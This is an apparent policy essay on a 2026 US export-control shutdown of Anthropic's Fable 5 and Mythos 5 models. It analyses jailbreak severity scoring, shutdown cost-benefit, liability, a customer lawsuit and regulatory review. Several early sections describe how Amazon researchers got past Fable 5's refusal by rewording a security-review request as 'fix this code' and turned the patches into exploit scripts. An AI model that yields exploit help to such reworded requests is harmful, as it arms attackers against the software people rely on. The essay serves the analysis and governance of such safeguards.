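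The administration never published its standard, and its officials described several. They reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which implies the strictest standard, under which any bypass justifies a shutdown. But one official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Together, these remarks suggest that any bypass was enough if the model was as capable as Mythos. That is more reasonable than the strict version, because bypassing the safeguards on a more capable model can do more harm.

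Officials also made the stronger claim that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). If so, the jailbreak would meet the second and third standards too. In his letter, Lutnick used another test, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

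Anthropic relied on three standards in its statement on the night of the shutdown. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that no jailbreak reported to it had led to a harmful result, and that other public models could do the same things. The last point is the strongest, because a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous and the absence of harm three days after launch proves very little. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over an imminent catastrophe, a far stricter standard than it needed to win the argument in June.

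### What Amazon found

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's report. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She also signed the open letter against the controls, but the other signatories apparently knew of the report's contents only second-hand.

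Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly listed flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Fable 5 produced patches, as Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, and it had to find the flaws to patch them. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

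A script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack that the patch should stop, so the same script can also be used as an exploit. Amazon's concerns centred on these "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris replied that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that helping them do this "is not a guardrail bypass".

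She is probably right that the work was ordinary, but the researchers still bypassed the safeguard. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much the same work when they reworded it. Whether the safeguard should have blocked the first request is a separate question. Anthropic's guidance, published after the models returned, lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By those categories, most of what Amazon obtained was benign, but the one piece of exploit code is harder to classify.

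### Whether the jailbreak added danger

Anthropic reproduced the exploit on eight other models and found that three of them, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report, including the government, can repeat the test. The government hasn't published a competing result.

More importantly, the test shows that weaker models can do what Amazon asked of Fable 5, but not how much more Fable 5 would do if asked in the same way. Amazon used flaws that were already public or that its own researchers had planted, and finding those may not require Mythos's abilities. Suppose an attacker gave Fable 5 the code of a widely used banking program and asked the model to fix it. If Fable 5 patched something nobody had found before, the patch would reveal the flaw to the attacker, and Haiku 4.5 probably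 couldn't have done the same. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither its account nor Moussouris's describes an attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

Officials took the NSA's check of Amazon's findings as "proof", but the agency may have confirmed only that Amazon's prompts worked, which Anthropic did not dispute. Or it may have tried the prompts on much harder targets and found that they worked there, which would fit the claim that Fox Business reported. Nobody has published the agency's results, so the central technical question about the June order remains open.

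Another claim circulating that week was that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during a test exercise. Senator Mark Warner reportedly said the agency's director had told him this. *The Once and Future Fable 4* traces the claim to a series of misunderstandings, though it accepts that Mythos gave the testers a lot of help. Even if the claim were accurate, it would show how dangerous Mythos is without its safeguards, not whether "fix this code" gives the public the same abilities.

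The evidence of actual misuse is even weaker. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting, wrote that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. But in the Semafor story itself, Albergotti describes a group that had gained access to Mythos. That is a different problem, because someone who can use Mythos doesn't need to jailbreak Fable. Neither report mentions any damage.

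CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards, though Anthropic is the main source for this. The praise is useful evidence that Fable 5 was hard to misuse in general. But CAISI praised the old safeguards even though they had let "fix this code" through, so the praise doesn't show how much harm that gap could have done.

### Rating a jailbreak

On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth measures how many targets and kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

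Anthropic later published an early draft of a scoring system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no real concern, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the last. Assessors score the four criteria and add up the results. They can raise the final level if they think the total understates the risk, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other criteria.

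The table applies the draft to Amazon's jailbreak and to a hypothetical universal one. In the hypothetical case, a researcher spends three months writing a long prompt that makes Fable 5 do everything Mythos 5 can do, and reports it only to Anthropic. The ratings are rough estimates.

| Criterion | "Fix this code" | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, if Anthropic's comparison holds | Maximum |
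| Breadth | Low to moderate: several flaws, one kind of task | Maximum |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate: a simple prompt, then manual work | High: the attacker pastes in the prompt |
| Discoverability | High: three ordinary words | None while the prompt stays secret |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Amazon's jailbreak gets the lowest rating solely because of the capability gain criterion. If the NSA had shown that the technique found flaws no other model could find, the assessors would have had to consider the other three criteria, and the technique could have received a fairly high rating because it is so easy to discover. The invented jailbreak would also become more serious if someone posted the prompt online, even though the model hadn't changed.

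Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Adding the scores is questionable because high scores for ease and discoverability can offset a tiny capability gain. Multiplying them would be closer to how harm works, because a technique that gives attackers almost nothing stays fairly harmless however many of them use it. Assessors using the draft can raise a level but not lower it, so they will probably tend to overrate trivial jailbreaks. Overrating them is the safer mistake unless a government treats a high rating as grounds for a shutdown.

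Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic modelled its proposed CJS scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of rating software flaws. Companies use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to patch first. The CJS scale could similarly help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't specify a level at which a model should go offline. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the worst jailbreaks, but it doesn't promise to suspend the model. The companies working on the scale do not appear to have agreed on a final version.

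*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives higher scores to those that work on more companies' models. Anthropic's scale, by contrast, gives a lower score when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The share of vendors affected makes up 25% of 0DIN's score, and the share of individual models affected makes up another 15%. The rest depends on how many subjects the technique works for and how dangerous the answers are.

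0DIN's approach makes sense for deciding how many companies to warn, but Anthropic's is better for deciding whether to shut down a single model, because taking one offline achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

### A formula for the benefit of a shutdown

A severity rating doesn't take account of what a shutdown costs or what attackers would do next. A simple formula does:

**Benefit of a shutdown = harm expected with the model available − harm expected with only the alternatives available − cost of the outage**

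Expected harm here means the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. All three terms cover the same period, such as the time it takes to fix the safeguards. If the result is positive, the shutdown does more good than harm.

Suppose a jailbroken model will take two weeks to fix. Leaving it available during that time carries a 5% chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $500 million. Shutting it down would cost users $100 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

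| | Attackers have a close substitute | Attackers have only weak substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with the model available | $500 million | $500 million |
| Harm with only the alternatives | $490 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the outage | $100 million | $100 million |
| Benefit of a shutdown | −$90 million | +$300 million |

The model's danger and the cost of the outage are the same in both columns, so only the second term changes the answer. With these numbers, a shutdown is worthwhile if the alternatives would lead to less than $400 million of harm. In effect, Anthropic was arguing that the left-hand column described Fable 5, while officials who thought the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities were arguing that the right-hand column did.

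Nobody could have estimated the first term with much confidence in June. But testers can give two models the same tasks and compare the results, so the difference between the first two terms is easier to study than either term alone.

A shutdown also has to do better than less drastic measures. Suppose the developer in the right-hand column could block the suspicious requests for two weeks at a cost of $10 million, which would cut the expected harm to $150 million. The benefit would be $340 million, more than the shutdown's, and everyone else could keep using the model.

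### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments often have to act on a threat before they are sure of it. A regulator that waited for actual harm would be too late to prevent a catastrophe, and officials had Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos as evidence. David Sacks made a version of this argument in June, when he wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026).

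Under this formula, officials can reasonably suspend a model even if they think the danger is probably exaggerated. Suppose they don't know which column applies. A mistaken shutdown loses $90 million and a justified one gains $300 million, so a shutdown is worthwhile if they think there is more than about a 23% chance that attackers have only weak substitutes. The necessary probability would be much lower if the possible harm were a pandemic instead of a $10 billion cyberattack.

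But this justifies a suspension only while the uncertainty lasts. Officials can reduce the uncertainty by trying the jailbreak on harder targets, which should take days rather than months. An emergency order should therefore expire quickly unless the tests confirm the suspected risk. Lutnick's controls applied until further notice, so the government had no deadline for showing that its suspicions were right.

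### Whether a strict standard would stop every release

Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, the industry would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. That argument is sound if any proven bypass would justify a recall. Many security experts think unbreakable safeguards are impossible, and if they are right, every model would fail that standard once someone tried hard enough.

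The administration could reply that it meant to apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos. That would exempt most models on the market at first, but fewer as other developers caught up. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. US officials would then have to choose between stopping nearly all new American frontier models and making exceptions.

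Releases continued after June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI began selling its GPT-5.6 models more widely in July, after a preview that the government had requested. Those models can presumably be jailbroken too, so the government probably wasn't applying the strict standard to them. The standard is still dangerous, because every model fails it, and officials who apply it unevenly can shut down whichever company they like. The R Street Institute also saw this danger in the June order.

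### What defenders lose

Taking a model offline also takes it away from people who use it to protect computer systems. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Mythos Preview, the April version, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

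The June order even affected the NSA, which had checked Amazon's findings. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts would lose access to Mythos, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

This loss belongs in the formula's second term, the harm expected with only the alternatives available. If defenders find fewer flaws without the model, more attacks will succeed and that harm will rise. In the right-hand column of the example, if the defenders' loss added $200 million of expected harm, the benefit of a shutdown would fall from $300 million to $100 million. If it added more than $300 million, the shutdown would do more harm than good.

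In their open letter, which Kahn quotes, the security professionals protested that the government was taking "the best capabilities" away from defenders. That complaint is in tension with their argument that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can, and losing Fable 5 for two weeks does defenders little harm beyond the trouble of switching. If Fable 5 is much better, the shutdown harms defenders more, but a successful jailbreak would also be more useful to attackers.

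The case against suspending Mythos 5 is much clearer. Only selected partners had access, and they were using it for defence, so suspending it hurt defenders while keeping it from very few attackers. Amazon's finding about Fable 5's safeguards gave the government little reason to suspend Mythos 5. If the government was worried about one partner's suspected links to China, it could have asked Anthropic to cut off only that partner. It had already made such a request about a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly complied.

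### The ratchet

If regulators accept any new model that is only slightly more dangerous than those already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose they accept increases of up to 10%, and each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last. After ten releases, the newest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, although every release met the standard.

A developer can raise the baseline with its own models. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own. The other three, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, so the result did not depend on the Claude models, but in another case it might.

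The Log4Shell example shows that the baseline can also move for a good reason. Finding the flaw no longer helps attackers much because defenders know about it and can look for it, so the danger has fallen. When the baseline moves because a second company has released an equally dangerous model, the danger is no lower, since attackers now have two ways to do the same damage.

The formula has the same flaw if a government applies it to one model at a time. Suppose the close substitute in the left-hand column of the example is a rival American model. Removing either model alone barely reduces the harm, so neither shutdown is worthwhile by itself. Removing both cuts the expected harm from $500 million to $100 million and costs $200 million in outages, for a net benefit of $200 million. The R Street Institute saw the lack of similar controls on GPT-5.5 as a sign that the case against Fable 5 was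 weak, but it could equally have been an argument for restricting both models.

A better rule would count as alternatives only the tools that the government can't remove, such as open weights that people have already downloaded, and would assess together all the models it can remove. That would stop two companies from each using the other's model as an excuse. Each new open-weight release would still permanently raise the baseline for comparison, so regulators would also need a fixed upper limit, such as reliable help with a biological weapon, beyond which a comparison with other models is no defence.

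### When to restore access

Officials should restore a suspended model when their reason for suspending it no longer holds. If they acted because a jailbreak gave attackers something unavailable elsewhere, they should restore access once the developer has fixed the safeguards or tests have shown that the jailbreak never added much danger. In the second case, the developer shouldn't have to fix anything to get its model back.

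Demanding safeguards that nobody can bypass would be too strict, but blocking only the exact technique in the original report is not enough, because an attacker can reword the request. A high block rate can also be misleading. Anthropic's new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, which matters more than the percentage. Testers should therefore look at what a persistent attacker can obtain after many attempts, with different wordings and on difficult targets.

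One official gave Axios another condition, that the government's own national security systems should be "hardened enough" before a Mythos-level model comes out. Giving defenders a head start is sensible, and Project Glasswing was built on the same idea. But if restoring access depends on this condition, the developer has to wait for government agencies to patch their computers, which it can't make them do, so the head start should have an end date.

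The government can also restore access in stages. Its partial approval on 26 June covered around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Starting with vetted defenders is sound, since they gain the most from the model and are the least likely to misuse it. For the same reasons, the government could have exempted them from the order on the first day.

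The most useful test of Fable 5 would have been fairly simple. CAISI could have given Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same unfamiliar code, asked both to fix it, and checked whether Fable 5 found dangerous flaws that GPT-5.5 missed. If it found none, there would have been little reason to keep it offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier.

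## Who is responsible when a model is shut down

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, whether or not it was dangerous. Anthropic and the administration each held the other responsible, but they often meant different things by the word. Being responsible can mean causing a risk, having a duty to act on it, bearing the loss or answering for the decision. When a health inspector closes a restaurant, the cook who left the meat out caused the risk, the inspector had the duty to act and must defend the closure if the owner appeals, and the waiters lose their wages even though they did nothing wrong. When a model goes offline, these responsibilities fall on at least six parties.

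| | Causing the risk | Duty to act | Bearing the loss | Answering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model and its safeguards | Fix the flaw, or withdraw the model if it can't | Lost sales and trust | To customers, regulators and investors |
| Misusing user | Does the actual harm | Obey the law | Loses one tool among several | To a criminal court, if anyone finds them |
| Person who reports the flaw | Little, unless the report reaches attackers | Usually none in law | Usually none | Rarely to anyone |
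| Cloud host | Sells access and supplies computing power | Cut access when the law requires it | Lost sales | To its customers, and to BIS if it helps break an order |
| Government | Little, though a bad order can weaken defenders | Protect the public within its legal powers | Very little | To Congress and sometimes the courts |
| Customers | Usually none | Keep a fallback for critical work | Most of the disruption | To their own clients |

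As far as anyone knows, the June shutdown involved no misuse by users, so it affected people who had done nothing wrong. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that would not help a customer who suffered a loss because a model was shut down.

The government chose the measure but bore little of the harm, apart from some NSA analysts losing access to Mythos. Anthropic lost sales every day, so it had a strong reason to end the outage. Officials had much less reason to hurry, which makes it more important that someone can require them to justify an order afterwards.

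### The argument over June

The administration blamed Anthropic for the shutdown. In a post on X quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), David Sacks said the company had not cooperated with "a reasonable safety request". Reece suspects that the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon played a larger part than Sacks claimed.

According to Herrera and Nolan, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If Anthropic had removed them, customers would have lost access a few hours earlier, so its failure to do so can't explain why they lost access. That failure may explain why the outage was so hard to end, since Anthropic could have reversed a voluntary withdrawal without a licence and kept its foreign engineers at work.

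The administration has a better argument about the other option, fixing the jailbreak. If Anthropic had offered that afternoon to block requests resembling Amazon's, Fable 5 might have stayed online. Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything, and the accounts of the calls conflict. Anyone who believes the officials can reasonably blame Anthropic in part.

Anthropic says the government caused the outage by issuing an order that no company could apply to only some of its customers. BIS had for years treated remote use of software as outside the export rules, so Anthropic had no legal reason to collect passports. This weakens the criticism that it should have known its customers' nationalities. Developers do have a reason now, and in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises them and their customers to consider whether they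 need nationality checks. Lutnick also reportedly told Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline. If so, officials wanted the general outage and can't blame it on gaps in Anthropic's records.

The difficulty of obeying would have been a weak defence in court. FedEx sued the Commerce Department over export rules that it called "virtually impossible" for a carrier to follow, because it handled about 15 million packages a day and could not check what was in them. It had already paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, Judge John Bates (2020) dismissed the case because the rules had a rational connection to national security, which was all that the Constitution's due process clause required. The D.C. Circuit (2022) affirmed and accepted that the department could hold FedEx liable for aiding violations it did not know about.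 A cloud company that kept selling Fable 5 after the letter would have run a similar risk.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order singled out foreigners mostly because export control was the only tool immediately available. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* is more critical, calling export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Both descriptions are plausible, but the choice of tool doesn't explain why the order had no exemptions or end date.

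Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the crackdown. But asking for regulation doesn't make someone responsible for whatever regulation follows, and Amodei's June essay had asked for independent testing and protection against arbitrary decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, also quoted there, takes the more reasonable view that Anthropic invited far-reaching controls, but that the order was still a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

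On the evidence so far, Anthropic was responsible for the gap in its safeguards and perhaps for responding to it too slowly, but the government was responsible for the gap leading to a worldwide outage with no end date.

### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government that Fable 5 had a problem. By then, Amazon had invested in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, sold Fable 5 to its own cloud customers and used Mythos as one of Project Glasswing's launch partners. Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude.

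Amazon stood to gain from a shutdown as a rival developer but to lose as an investor, particularly because Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public. The potential loss makes the warning more believable. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but almost certain that he knew how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting on. One Amazon engineer told them that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched".

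Officials could check whether the jailbreak worked by typing in the prompts, whatever Jassy's motives were. His motives matter more in weighing the judgement he conveyed, that the jailbreak was serious enough to bring to a cabinet secretary, because nobody can check that by repeating a test. A government that hears from an interested party should therefore accept the evidence but form its own view of the danger.

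Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government did not handle this properly. He says the shutdown resulted from a competitor's private report, which officials judged behind closed doors without independent validation. Under such a system, he writes, outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He overstates the lack of validation, since officials say the NSA checked Amazon's findings. But no one outside the government checked them before the order, and the NSA's results are still secret. The R Street Institute asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for every newly found flaw, "regardless of who makes the claim". Who reports a flaw should not matter, as long as the government tests the report and publishes what it can.

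A company in Amazon's position has a duty to give the developer the full technical report no later than the government receives it. Amazon seems to have met this duty, since it told Anthropic promptly. The company should also tell the developer that it is going to the government, unless it has good reason to think the developer would hide evidence. It is unclear from accounts of that week whether Anthropic knew about Jassy's conversation with Bessent before officials called.

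Amazon owed the government a written account that included the limits of its findings. Officials needed to know about the planted flaws and the manual work, and whether the researchers had tried the same prompts on older models. They also needed a list of Amazon's interests, though most of these were public. After that, a company with a stake in the outcome should leave the decision to others. Amazon did step back from the negotiations, according to Herrera and Nolan.

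Amazon could also have acted without calling anyone, by suspending Fable 5 on its own cloud service while Anthropic worked on a fix. There is no report that it did, and AWS told customers on Friday night that it was revoking access at Anthropic's request. Perhaps the people selling the model didn't know what the researchers had found. If they did know, Amazon apparently saw no need to stop selling the model even though it thought the flaw serious enough to mention to the Treasury Secretary. Officials could usefully have asked Jassy about this on Thursday.

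### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A customer brought the first court challenge to the order. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that drafts documents and manages cases for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Lutnick was among the defendants, and Anthropic was not a party.

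Legion asked the court to set the order aside and, in the meantime, to stop the government from enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it alleged violations of the 2018 export-control act, the emergency economic powers act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, but Legion wanted to rule out every possible justification. It argued that:

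- No existing export-control classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud.
- Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects.
- The jailbreak exposed an ability common to all frontier models.
- Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance.

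Rasser considers the last argument the most consequential, because the same doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against Trump's emergency tariffs.

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that it suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. Causation is awkward for Legion, an AI company's customer, because the government never ordered it to do anything, and Anthropic cut off the service. Legion argued in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had simply obeyed under threat of penalties. That argument is probably sufficient, because the Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a plaintiff can sue over an injury that the government causes by coercing someone else.

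Legion's Canadian developers strengthened its case. The order plainly covered them, so they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality. A company with only American staff would have had a weaker case, because the government could have argued that it had never barred those users and that they lost access because of Anthropic's poor records. Legion also had a contractual right to use the model, and Anthropic clearly wanted to restore it, so setting the order aside would very likely have remedied the injury.

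Legion would have had a harder time proving that its injury justified emergency relief. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, and said it could not win back ground lost to competitors. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about three days. A judge might have wondered how the model had become essential to the company's survival so quickly, and why Legion's developers couldn't go back to the model they had used the week before.

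The biggest obstacle was the export-control act, which exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In the leading case, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang challenged the Commerce Department's decision to cut it off from American exports over alleged forced labour. Judge Gregory Katsas (2022) explained that such a challenger can win only by showing that the department plainly broke a clear and specific prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in interpreting the law is not enough. He quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a phrase the Supreme Court endorsed in 2025.

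Under this standard, some of the most persuasive arguments against the June letter are much weaker. The definition of a "release" and the short list of military-intelligence countries both come from the department's regulations, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can ever support this kind of claim. He also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have clarified the department's powers, so Legion could not have relied much on the Remote Access Security Act. Legion's best arguments would have come from the statute, which limits interim controls to technologies identified through a public process and forbids controls on informational materials under the provision Lutnick cited. Even then, the court would have deferred heavily to the government on national security.

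The act does not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims, such as a free-speech challenge, so Legion still had some chance. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He and Katsas could both be right, because a letter with a weak legal basis can still be very hard to overturn.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July, so no judge ruled on these questions. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirmed the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In the same piece, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that the case was "never just about Legion" and that every company building on American AI faces the same threat.

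A federal court can't rule on a dispute that no longer exists, and Legion already had what it had asked for, an end to the order. Legion could have tried to continue the case, because courts are wary of defendants who stop a challenged action but remain free to resume it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. But Legion would have had to spend more on lawyers to get a ruling about a model it could already use.

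Anthropic had more at stake and more money, but it was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue. When asked about Legion's lawsuit, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. By contrast, it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court.

### What contracts say about the loss

Cloud contracts usually leave the customer to bear the cost of a government order. The provider can typically suspend a service when the law requires it. A *force majeure* clause excuses either side from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control, and often lists government action among those events. Most contracts also exclude lost profits and cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer has paid over a recent period.

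Suppose a company pays $3,000 a month for Fable 5 and loses a client worth $200,000 because its product stops working. A refund for 18 days would be $1,800, and the contract may not guarantee even that. The client may also demand compensation from the company, unless their contract has a similar clause.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, recommends remedies that increase with the length of a suspension: first notice and reduced fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to leave. The lawyers sell this kind of advice and had just represented a customer who lost access, but the gap they identify is real. Service-level agreements cover outages of minutes or hours, for which the customer gets a small credit, while termination clauses cover a service that is more or less permanently gone. An 18-day suspension falls between the two.

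The firm also wants AI companies to promise that no export-control action is pending or threatened, and to tell customers promptly if that changes. In June, that notice would have given customers an afternoon's warning at most. It would be more useful in a dispute that develops over weeks, though a developer might hesitate to announce a threat that may never be carried out.

Customers can protect themselves better by testing a substitute in advance. Legion could have kept its software compatible with an older Claude model or GPT-5.5 and accepted somewhat worse results for a while. A hospital that relies on one model for urgent work has a stronger duty to prepare a substitute than a company that uses it to write advertisements. But a developer can sometimes prevent a shutdown order, which its customers can't do, so it is reasonable for the developer to refund fees whatever the cause, and to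 pay more if the government shut the model down because the developer broke a promise to it. Large customers may be able to negotiate such a term, but people who accept standard terms can't.

The government is also unlikely to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts have long distinguished taking property from disrupting a business. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. In 1958, the Court also denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the Second World War. Legion's position resembles the steel customer's,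 and Anthropic's resembles the mine owners'.

### Review after an emergency order

If nobody will compensate the people who lose a model, the quality of the procedure matters more. Anthropic got a few hours' notice, no specific reasons and no hearing. Anyone directly harmed by a BIS administrative action can appeal within the bureau within 45 days, and this probably covers is-informed letters. But the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau, currently Jeffrey Kessler, who had joined some of the calls with Amodei. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Anthropic could also have applied for licences, which the government has up to 90 days to grant or refuse.

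Lutnick lifted the controls without improving the procedure. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's 30 June letter sets no criteria for imposing them again and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if he does. Customers had no say in imposing or lifting the controls.

Other industries also need emergency orders, and some have much faster reviews.

| Type of order | When it takes effect | Deadline for review | Who mainly bears the cost |
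|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | At once | No fixed deadline for an appeal | Developer and customers |
| Emergency suspension of an aviation certificate | At once | 5 days on whether there is an emergency, 60 days on the whole case | Certificate holder |
| Grounding of an aircraft type | At once | None fixed | Airlines and manufacturer |
| Order taking a dangerous trucking company off the road | At once | 10 days | Trucking company |
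| Disputed vehicle recall | After a final decision | None fixed | Manufacturer |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend the certificate that a pilot or airline needs to fly if it finds that there is an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, to review that finding. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can fly again while the appeal continues. The board must decide the full appeal within 60 days of filing, and the loser can go to a federal court.

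Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening, 14 June, to request a review. An independent body would have ruled by 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic might have lost, but the government would have had to explain the emergency to someone outside the administration's chain of command.

Aviation law offers less protection when a whole type of aircraft seems unsafe, which is closer to what happened to Fable 5. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The five-day review did not apply. Boeing bore much of the cost, setting aside more than $8 billion for its customers' losses. But the danger was much clearer than it was with Fable 5 in June, and airlines buying fleets of jets have far more bargaining power than a Claude subscriber.

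Vehicle recalls can be slow. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, then normally has 60 days to notify owners, and must repair the defect for free. If the carmaker denies the defect, the agency must make an initial decision, hear objections and make a final decision before it can order a recall. In September 2023 it made an initial decision that about 52 million airbag inflators were defective, and more than a year later it still hadn't made a final one. That would be too slow for a dangerous AI model. The rule on costs is more useful, since it makes the manufacturer, not its customers, pay for the manufacturer's mistake. But it would be unfair to apply that rule to a developer whose model turned out to be safe, and in that case the government should arguably pay.

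American trucking law has the most useful rule for a model shutdown. The Transportation Department can take a dangerous company's trucks off the road at once, but it must offer a review within ten days. It also can't impose any restriction "beyond that required to abate the hazard". Under that test, Lutnick would have struggled to justify cutting vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 over a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, or barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from helping to fix the flaw.

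Rasser proposes something similar for AI. A new agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a model before it could issue a temporary order. It would then need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Under this rule, the earliest possible order in June would have come on Monday evening, so the proposal needs an exception for an attack already under way. Thirty days is rather long for a model that customers use every day, and it would be sensible to add aviation's five-day check.

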